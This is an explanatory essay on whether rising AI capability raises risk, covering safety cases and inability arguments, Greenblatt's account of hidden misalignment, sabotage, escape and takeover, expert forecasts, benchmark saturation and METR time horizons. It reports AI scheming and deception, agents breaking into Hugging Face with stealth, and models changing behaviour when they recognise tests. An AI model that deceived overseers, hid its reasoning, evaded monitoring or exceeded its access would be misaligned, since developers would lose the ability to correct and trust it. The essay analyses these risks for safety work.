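# Does Growing AI Capability Signal Rising Danger? Arguments and Evidence

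## The argument from a shrinking list of unsolved tasks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that write text and code, translate, prove theorems and do other work that used to need a person. Tasks that defeated every system a few years ago are now routine. Some people who study AI treat each newly solved task as a warning. They argue that a program that cannot plan a cyberattack poses no danger of that kind, no matter who uses it or why, but that it is no longer harmless once it can plan one. Others think that most newly solved tasks have little to do with catastrophe, and that more capable systems will do far more good than harm.

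The dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time, and the agents that companies build on them, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. It attributes major risks to a system's capabilities, its generality and how deeply it is deployed, so a model can become riskier without gaining new capabilities if someone connects it to more systems.

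Lists of what computers cannot do are nearly as old as AI research. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that digital computers could handle only two. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of lecture slides, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks now outperform humans in three of the four fields where Dreyfus had seen AI stagnate, the exception being problem solving. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared advancing computer performance to a flood slowly covering a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic was already under water, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and social interaction was among the peaks, which he expected to be submerged within half a century.

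A rising waterline is no danger by itself. To get from one to the other, a person has to accept several further claims:

1. AI systems can do ever more tasks, so the list of tasks they cannot do shrinks.
2. Some of the tasks on that list are ones that a great harm requires.
3. While no system can do those tasks, incapacity protects people from AI-enabled harm of that kind.
4. Once systems can do them, protection must come from safeguards, meaning anything outside a system's own incapacity that prevents harm: training, filters, monitoring, security, law.
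5. Safeguards may lag behind capability.
6. If they do, risk rises as the list shrinks.

Few people dispute that AI can do a growing range of tasks. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the list of things AI cannot do as "diminishing". It also points out that a narrow tool could cause serious harm, since a system that excels at biotechnology could make dangerous pathogens easier to develop even if it could not trade stocks. Which tasks AI masters therefore matters more than how many, because one new capability could increase the danger more than thousands of others.

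A model's inability to do a harmful task is also an unusually good form of protection. It needs no maintenance, it works against every user, and no thief or careless employee can switch it off. Safeguards have none of these properties, and somebody has to build them, pay for them and keep them running against people who want them to fail.

The argument depends most on the claim that safeguards may lag. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons to expect this. Older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but a global or irreversible harm leaves no chance to apply the lesson. AI capabilities may also improve quickly and unpredictably, and competition may push companies to put speed ahead of safety. None of these reasons establishes how long the lag would be. Even if the first five claims are true, risk could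 still fall if safeguards improve faster than capabilities.

### Incapacity as evidence of safety

Safety engineers have a formal way to argue that a system is safe because it is incapable of serious harm. Before a major decision, developers in nuclear power, aviation and some other industries write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposed that AI developers do the same. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The paper's sketch of a safety case defines an unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer then argues that the system could not cause such an event even if it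 tried.

This is an *inability argument*, one of four kinds of argument that *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a security firm can credibly vouch that the diamond is secure (deference). Of the four, an inability argument must cover the most circumstances, because it requires the system to be harmless in any realistic setting, including on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power and no restrictions.

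A developer first asks a red team, a group that plays the attacker, how users or the system itself could cause the catastrophe. Testing those strategies directly would be reckless, so the red team designs "proxy tasks" that any system capable of the real strategy could also complete. For a terrorist seeking a bioweapon recipe, the proxy might be a set of questions about bioweapon development, with a score above 50% treated as a warning. For a system that copies itself across the internet and earns money to support itself, it might be opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Developers then train the system on the proxy tasks, preferably with human demonstrations, because ordinary prompting may not reveal everything the system can do. If the system still fails, the developer has the core of an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024),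 from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, applies the same method to cyberattacks, moving from risk models to proxy tasks to test results.

This argument works only if the extra training reliably draws out what the system can do, the system does not pick up the missing skill after release, and the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. One success on a proxy task shows that an ability exists, but even a hundred failures do not prove it is absent, because a better prompt or tool might still bring it out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that, across the field, current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. To address this, Clymer and colleagues propose a margin of safety. If a system fails even much easier versions of the task, a somewhat better prompt is unlikely to make it dangerous.

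A shrinking list of unsolved tasks reduces that margin. Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests as strong evidence that developers can gather now, but as weak in "scalability", the degree to which an argument still holds as systems grow more useful. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as supporting itself on the internet. They expect developers' safety arguments to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on the judgment of AI advisers.

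Google DeepMind has published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that a system secretly pursuing its own goals could do severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and a basic grasp of its own situation, and that test results showed the model lacked what it needed. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on this case and published the result as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They doubted that severe harm requires top-human stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, privileged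 access and a failure of ordinary checks caused the damage, without anyone at either company hiding anything.

The examples are good, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents. They show that one bad change can do enormous damage, but are weaker evidence about whether a system trying to do damage could get such a change past people looking for it. Another objection in the review is harder to answer. An AI product is more useful when it is aware of its situation, so the developer is working to create some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on.

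In a follow-up involving the person who led that review, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for an imagined robotics company that wants to write code with Gemini 2.5. The argument did not transfer because it assumed DeepMind's internal oversight, which a customer who buys the model does not get. What looked like an inability argument was therefore arguably a control argument. They also think that inability arguments "will likely no longer be viable" for the most capable systems, and point to the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This judgement about a trend rests on one incident, but it fits the order that Clymer and colleagues had predicted two years earlier.

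### From capability to harm

Losing an inability argument removes one reason for thinking a system safe, but it does not make the system dangerous. Whether the system causes harm also depends on things other than its capability.

*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries. *Propensity* is how often it chooses a given kind of action, such as breaking a rule. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) distinguishes between testing which tasks a model can complete and testing how it might behave while doing them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures four propensities, including risk aversion, with items such as a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. Systems with similar capabilities differed in these propensities, and the differences predicted how well they did on tasks. A capability score therefore leaves much of a system's behaviour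 undetermined.

Whether capability matters without propensity depends on who might do the harm. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI deception, grants that a system able to do harm creates some risk even if it has no inclination to, but considers that risk to be of a different order because people can tell a fully compliant system what to do. This is reassuring about a system that might pursue its own plans, but much less so about criminal misuse, since a fully compliant system would also obey a criminal.

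*Affordances* are the access, tools and freedom from checking that people give a system in use. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a system's capabilities set an upper limit on what it can do, and its affordances partly determine how close it gets to that limit in practice. Affordances are also easier to change than a model's inclinations. For example, an administrator can quickly revoke a password.

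Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses much the same divisions to explain why he expects risk to grow with capability. His *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* covers only misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, and describes three mechanisms.

- **Hidden misalignment becomes likelier.** More capable systems can do more reasoning that humans cannot read. Greenblatt thinks this makes it more probable that a system deceives and works against its developers without anyone detecting the problem or training it away.
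- **Systems get more use and more access.** People do not give current AI much high-stakes work, and they check the output when mistakes would be costly, mostly because the systems are not good enough for anything else to make sense. Better systems will run with less supervision because that is productive.
- **Systems can do more damage.** A more capable system has a better chance of sabotaging computer security or safety research from inside its assigned job, of escaping its developer's control, and of gaining power afterwards. Greenblatt treats an actual takeover as a hard problem for the AI even after an escape, since it would have to out-compete humanity.

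Because the mechanisms compound, he expects risk to climb steeply around the point where AI can replace large parts of human intellectual work. He guesses that AIs that speed up AI research threefold would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. His guess rises to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AIs that can only just fully automate the research. These guesses are not based on a data set, and he calls them very uncertain. They also assume a company that makes no particular effort against well-hidden misalignment, so they are not forecasts for a careful company.

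How the guesses change from stage to stage is more informative than their absolute values. Between the first two stages, the research speed-up grows a little more than threefold, while the estimated risk grows twentyfold. Even the lowest risk estimate is above the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Their definition of catastrophe starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which is far less severe than a takeover.

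It is close to common sense that companies will give better systems more work. The claim that hidden misalignment becomes more likely is less secure, because it rests on predictions about how developers will train future models and whether the models' reasoning stays readable. Greenblatt says the risk is generally much lower if the reasoning does stay readable. A developer who found a better training method could also make a stronger model better behaved than its weaker predecessor.

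Better behaviour would not settle the matter, however, and some arithmetic shows why. *Expected harm* is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its size, summed over outcomes. For one kind of harm it breaks down roughly as follows:

expected harm = uses × harmful attempts per use × chance of success × damage per success

An attempt here can come from the system or from a user who directs it. Affordances bear on every factor except perhaps the attempts, propensity bears on the attempts, and capability bears mainly on the chance of success and the damage. Safeguards can push down any of the four. Take two imaginary systems, with invented figures and the same damage from each success:

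| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Harmful attempts per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harmful attempts in total | 100 | 50 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 4% |
| Expected number of harms | 1 | 2 |

The stronger system causes two harms instead of one, even though its developer could truthfully report that misbehaviour per use had fallen by 90% and harm per use had fallen from one in a million to 0.4 in a million. To keep the total at one, the rate of attempts would have had to fall twentyfold. If each success also did three times the damage, because the system now had access to something more valuable, the total harm would be six times the original.

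The formula treats the number of attempts and their chance of success as independent, which is an important simplification. A system or a criminal with good judgement would try only when the odds were favourable, so better judgement would lower the number of attempts and raise the success rate. An observer who counted only the attempts would mistake growing competence for restraint.

### Where the argument can fail

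The same formula also shows four points at which the inference from greater capability to greater danger can fail, so more capable systems need not be more dangerous on balance.

The tasks AI has solved may not be the dangerous ones. A serious attack usually requires several different abilities, some of them physical or social, and progress on mathematics problems can leave one of those abilities still missing. Anyone who raises the alarm over a new result needs to explain which harm the lack of that skill had been preventing. The CrowdStrike outage complicates this argument. If an ordinary mistake with privileged access can crash millions of computers, then lack of skill was never the main protection against harms of that type, and new access could add far more to the risk than new skills would.

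Test scores may not carry over to the world, because a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule and leaves out most of what makes real work difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the risk seriously, accepts that even superhuman performance alone does not establish danger, because the consequences depend on how people use the system, how its outputs reach the world and whether safeguards hold. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also emphasise the time that institutions need to adopt new technology. But scores can also understate what a system can do, since users add tools, memory and better prompts that the testers did not have, and a model that recognises a test may adjust its behaviour. Anyone who distrusts alarming benchmark results should therefore be equally wary of the reassuring results used to argue that AI is safe because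 it cannot do certain tasks.

Growing capability also helps defenders. The skill that lets an attacker find a flaw in a program also lets its owner find and repair it, which lowers the chance of success in the formula for every later attacker. How much this helps depends on who gets the skill first and how fast a repair can spread. It could easily be enough for software but not for disease, because a company can update a million computers overnight but nobody can protect a million people that quickly. 80,000 Hours worries that automated research could produce new weapons faster than anyone can build protection against them. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, give attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day, and the attackers may need less time to use it.

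A different kind of reply is that the benefits may exceed the harms, which a person can argue while granting that risk rises with every task solved. 80,000 Hours, despite the concerns in its guide, expects that advanced AI could bring life-saving medical breakthroughs and innovations to fight climate change, and anyone who slows the technology down has to count the people it would have saved. In the worked example, the stronger system delivered five times the uses with twice the harm. Most people would accept that trade if each harm were a stolen password. If each were an epidemic, the extra uses would have to be worth an enormous amount, and if it were a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, later benefits could not make up for it. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators accept only lower probabilities for more extreme outcomes, as aviation authorities already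 do when they weigh an accident's severity against its likelihood.

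## How fast hard tests and listed tasks have been solved

The argument starts from the claim that AI can do ever more tasks. People can skew the evidence for this claim by picking tasks that AI has just solved, or skew it the other way by thinking up harder ones. A fairer check uses a list written before the results came in, ideally with dates attached. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has kept such a list since 2016.

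### Tasks that researchers dated in advance

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked authors from two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would manage each of 32 tasks (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. Each task went to a random subset, in one case only 24 people. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues and covered 39 tasks, including the original 32. Each person estimated dates for only four tasks, but each task still received around 250 estimates. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In the peer-reviewed version of the 2024 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at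 similar rates.

The 2023 questionnaire defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, get an AI to do it within a year. A successful demonstration therefore shows that a task is feasible, but a task without one may be feasible too, because perhaps nobody has tried it.

Half of the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The researchers fitted a curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The forecast date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the forecast date was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. A long-range date from these surveys could easily be off by a factor of two because of the question wording alone.

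In 2016, respondents expected machines to do 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years. In 2023, respondents expected machines to do nearly all of the 39 tasks within ten years (the paper counts four exceptions but then lists six). Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 shared tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. The expected date for machines that beat humans at everything moved much more, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It was 2042 in a December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

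The table grades eleven of the tasks. The dates are the years in which the surveys gave even odds.

| Task | Forecast (survey) | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 (2016) | Met in 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 (2016) | Met in 2020 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from screen video | 2022 (2016) | Unmet as worded |
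| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 (2016) | Not shown at that speed |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 (2016) | Very probably met by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 (2016) | Met in 2025 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 (2016) | Unmet |
| Build a website that takes payments, unaided | By 2028 (2023) | Probably met |
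| Routinely devise and prove theorems for top journals | 2060 (2016), 2045 (2023) | Partly met |
| Solve a famous open mathematical problem, unaided | 2050 (2023) | Solved, but with human steering |
| Wire a new house | 2040 (2023) | Unmet |

Games were the first of the listed tasks to be solved. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm reported that their program Pluribus beat professionals over 10,000 hands of six-player poker. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) built Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Whether StarCraft counts as solved depends on how the task is worded. AlphaStar, built by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), rated above 99.8% of ranked players, but it received game data through a special interface, whereas the survey had specified video of the screen. A player in the top 0.2% is also some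 way short of the best.

Teachers in a study by Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) rated argumentative essays by ChatGPT higher than those by secondary-school students. These were not history essays, so the match with the survey's task is close but imperfect. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human entrant scored 90. That was about 25 years earlier than forecast, although the questions had already been public for months.

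The evidence on the payment website is indirect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays Eli Tyre's claim that he built software for two months with 70 hours of his own screen time, work that Anthropic's model Fable estimated would once have taken at least 7,000 hours. A model's estimate of its own usefulness deserves some suspicion, but even if the true figure were 700 hours, a payment site would look like a modest job by comparison. However, Tyre steered the work, while the survey's task allows no human input after the specification.

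On fiction, Zvi thinks AI systems are still remarkably bad at writing, and he quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who keeps trying to get good prose out of them and finds it very hard. Progress has been slowest on the physical tasks. In 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry, but much more slowly than a shop employee would. No company appears to have claimed that a robot can wire a house.

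### Open mathematical problems

The survey's hardest task was solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In 2023 the respondents gave even odds of this happening within 27 years, but it took three. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI system Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed.

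Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the language and its mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers ran several independent proof checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

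A checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it proves the right theorem, so the volunteers also compared Alpöge's statement with the one in Mathlib. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that all 175,187 files compiled, that the proof used no extra unproven assumptions, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Most published theorems get far less scrutiny in their first week.

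According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version of the hypothesis, but the certificate covers only the classical one. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Zvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 lines of Lean, which should help, though that is still a lot to read.

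The result also falls a little short of the survey's task, which allowed no further human input. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude made rapid progress near the end. Lean can verify the proof but not his account of who did what. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he gave this account in the week of the company's stock-market listing. Still, if he is right only that Claude supplied much of the technical argument, the 2050 forecast was badly wrong.

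Zvi also lists a proof by Anthropic that VP is not equal to VNP. This problem is an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, and the proof does not settle P versus NP itself. This second result deserves less weight for now, because a line in a newsletter is much weaker evidence than a certificate from two independent organisations. People had posed both questions long before, whereas the survey's task on publishable theorems requires a system that also comes up with the theorems, and does so routinely.

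The forecasters' errors differ by type of task. Their predicted dates were roughly right or somewhat too late for games, decades too late for mathematics, and too early for laundry. A computer can easily check answers in games and mathematics, so developers can let a system make millions of attempts and train it on the ones that succeed. Attempts at folding a shirt take longer, and nobody can score a novel automatically. Most of the unsolved tasks on the list are physical, depend on human taste, or require completing a long project without help. This matters for the argument about danger because a program can check the outcome of some harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer, while others require physical work in a laboratory.

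### Benchmarks from launch to latest score

Benchmarks measure the speed of progress more finely than eleven yes-or-no grades. Each benchmark below was hard for the best models available when it came out.

| Benchmark | Best score near launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2% (October 2023) | 80.9% on the "Verified" subset (November 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025) | 44.4% (February 2026) |
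| ARC-AGI-2 | Low single digits (March 2025) | 77.1% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in open-source software, using hidden tests to check each fix. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved about 2% of the problems in the original paper by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a 500-problem subset that human reviewers had screened. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reported that the model scored 44.4% on this exam and 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

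The two ARC-AGI tests come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. ARC-AGI-2 uses puzzles with coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 puts the system in small interactive environments without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. The foundation reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 around the test's launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

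FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Fourteen months after the tier launched, Epoch declared it saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer separate the best models.

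### One scale for many tests

These benchmarks differ in subject, difficulty and scoring, so nobody can average their scores and get a rate of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the two:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

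When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of results. Enough models have results on both older and newer benchmarks to link them, so models from 2023 and 2026 can go on the same scale even if no single benchmark could usefully measure both.

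The zero point and unit size of Epoch's scale are arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 125.8 (March 2023), o1 at 142.3 (December 2024), GPT-5 at 150 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra at 167 (September 2026). Scores rose by about 9 points a year over the first interval, 12 over the second and 16 over the third. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. By this measure, progress accelerated around 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

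A steady rise in capability can produce a sudden jump on a single benchmark. Zvi notes that scores on a fixed benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve, because the easiest and hardest questions are usually closer in difficulty than the designers think. A model that can barely answer the easy ones is therefore close to answering nearly all of them. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% while the index's top score rose by roughly 17 points, just over a year of ordinary progress.

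A jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months does not show that AI research has suddenly sped up. But if the steps of a dangerous task are also similar in difficulty to one another, a test score near zero would offer little reassurance. Systems could then go from almost always failing at the task to doing it reliably within about a year, with no break in the trend as a warning.

The newest models in November 2026 had similar scores. Zvi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index. On Artificial Analysis's separate composite index, Fable 5.2 led with 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 61. But early users of Neon were enthusiastic, and some said it had solved problems that Fable could not. A composite score can't show such differences, because two models can reach the same total with different strengths.

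### When a benchmark stops separating models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation across 60 text-based benchmarks. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from major developers and kept those with good documentation, regular use and current results. They then added others to cover more languages and formats. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties.

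They call a benchmark saturated when its top models have statistically indistinguishable scores and are close to the highest score that seems attainable. To measure this they compare the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's score, s₅. The first step is to estimate how much each score (s, as a fraction) could vary by chance on a test with n questions:

standard error of s = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

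The usual formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the ordinary formula would give the huge ones almost no uncertainty. They combine the two standard errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and then calculate:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / combined standard error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

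The index is 1 when the top five models have equal scores and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The formula used for the standard error can determine whether a benchmark counts as saturated. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%. With the researchers' formula, the combined standard error is about 10 percentage points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which they class as high. With the usual formula, the standard error would be about 2.3 points and the index about 0.05, which they class as low.

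To test how much such choices matter, the researchers switched to the ordinary formula. The ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same class out of five. Their ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore fairly reliable, but their count of saturated benchmarks is much less so.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. This trend was not statistically significant, so the raw comparison only weakly supports the idea that benchmarks become saturated as they age. However, age was one of the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that considered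 many properties together.

Test size was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests were less saturated. This is partly due to the formula, since more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores. The practical advice still holds, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Several popular ways of slowing benchmark saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public test questions speed up saturation, but they had only four private benchmarks to compare with 56 public ones, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect. Benchmarks made by experts did seem less saturated than others of similar age,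 and the researchers name ARC-AGI among those that had stayed unsaturated.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a much simpler definition of saturation. They collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used to evaluate their models and counted one as saturated if any model had reached 80% accuracy. By that standard, 27 were saturated and 25 were not. Of the 25 unsaturated benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024, and two from before 2023. They conclude that nearly all benchmarks from before 2025 have been surpassed, which overstates their own figures. Ten of the unsaturated benchmarks predate 2025, so at most 27 of 37 pre-2025 benchmarks, or 73%, were saturated.

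The two definitions can give opposite results. If the top five models score between 82% and 97% on a large test, it is saturated by Deveci and Ataman's definition, even though it still ranks the models well. If all five score about 40%, it has a high index under Akhtar and colleagues' method, even though no model can do most of it. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation in their definition, but their index cannot detect it because they take the best observed score as the ceiling. The 80% mark is more relevant to how fast AI is mastering tasks, since the index measures whether a benchmark can still tell the leading models apart.

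This may also be why age matters so much in one study and so little in the other. Designers make new benchmarks hard, so scores start low and pass 80% only with time. The top five models' scores can be close together however old the benchmark is. Deveci and Ataman also observed that developers stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. Akhtar and colleagues included only benchmarks with recent results, so they probably missed some of the most thoroughly solved ones.

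### What a high score can hide

Many benchmarks have flaws. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or overlap with training data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the full set of 500, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer who fixed every bug properly could still fail many of these problems, so scores far above 84% are hard to explain by skill alone.

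Errors in a test can also make models look worse than they are. Epoch's review of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of all its problems and left Tier 4 with 43 corrected problems, down from 50. The launch score of about 5% and the later 97.6% are therefore not strictly comparable, but the rise is still real. If Tier 4 had the same error rate and every faulty problem was impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the original set, far more than the early models did.

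Exposure in training is harder to measure. A model that has seen a question, or one much like it, may repeat an answer without being able to work it out. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some SWE-bench problems in training, and Akhtar and colleagues cite its conclusion that scores increasingly reflect familiarity with the software projects involved. Deveci and Ataman point out that scores often fall again when a field gets a harder benchmark. The drop could mean that memorization had raised the earlier scores, or just that the new questions are harder. Open problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, avoid this issue because training data can't contain a proof that no one has found.

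Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its memory. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for it on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The foundation rightly treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between models. The higher figure matters more for an inability argument, because a developer who had tested only with the standard harness could have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to do the remaining third.

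The choice of which tasks become benchmarks is also biased. Designers prefer questions with one correct answer that a program can score in seconds, and training works best on these same tasks. Progress on them therefore probably exaggerates progress on work that depends on judgement. Zvi describes a test from Anthropic called TASTE, which measures whether models have good taste in AI safety research. Once the testers remove a shortcut, newer models do worse than older ones, and some fall below chance. It is hard to tell whether the models are getting worse at this kind of judgement or the answer key reflects one company's opinion, because there is no agreed right answer.

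Most benchmark questions also take much less than a working day to answer, while a serious project, harmful or useful, can take weeks and go wrong at any point. The research organisation METR tries to account for this by rating tasks on how long they take a skilled person.

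## The length of task that AI agents can finish

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it because scores on ordinary benchmarks had no clear meaning for real work. An employer may not know what work a model can do if it scores 44% on an exam, but can picture a two-hour job.

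### How METR times people and tests models

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates as it tests new models, describes the procedure.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times.
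2. A model attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had, and a program scores the results.
3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
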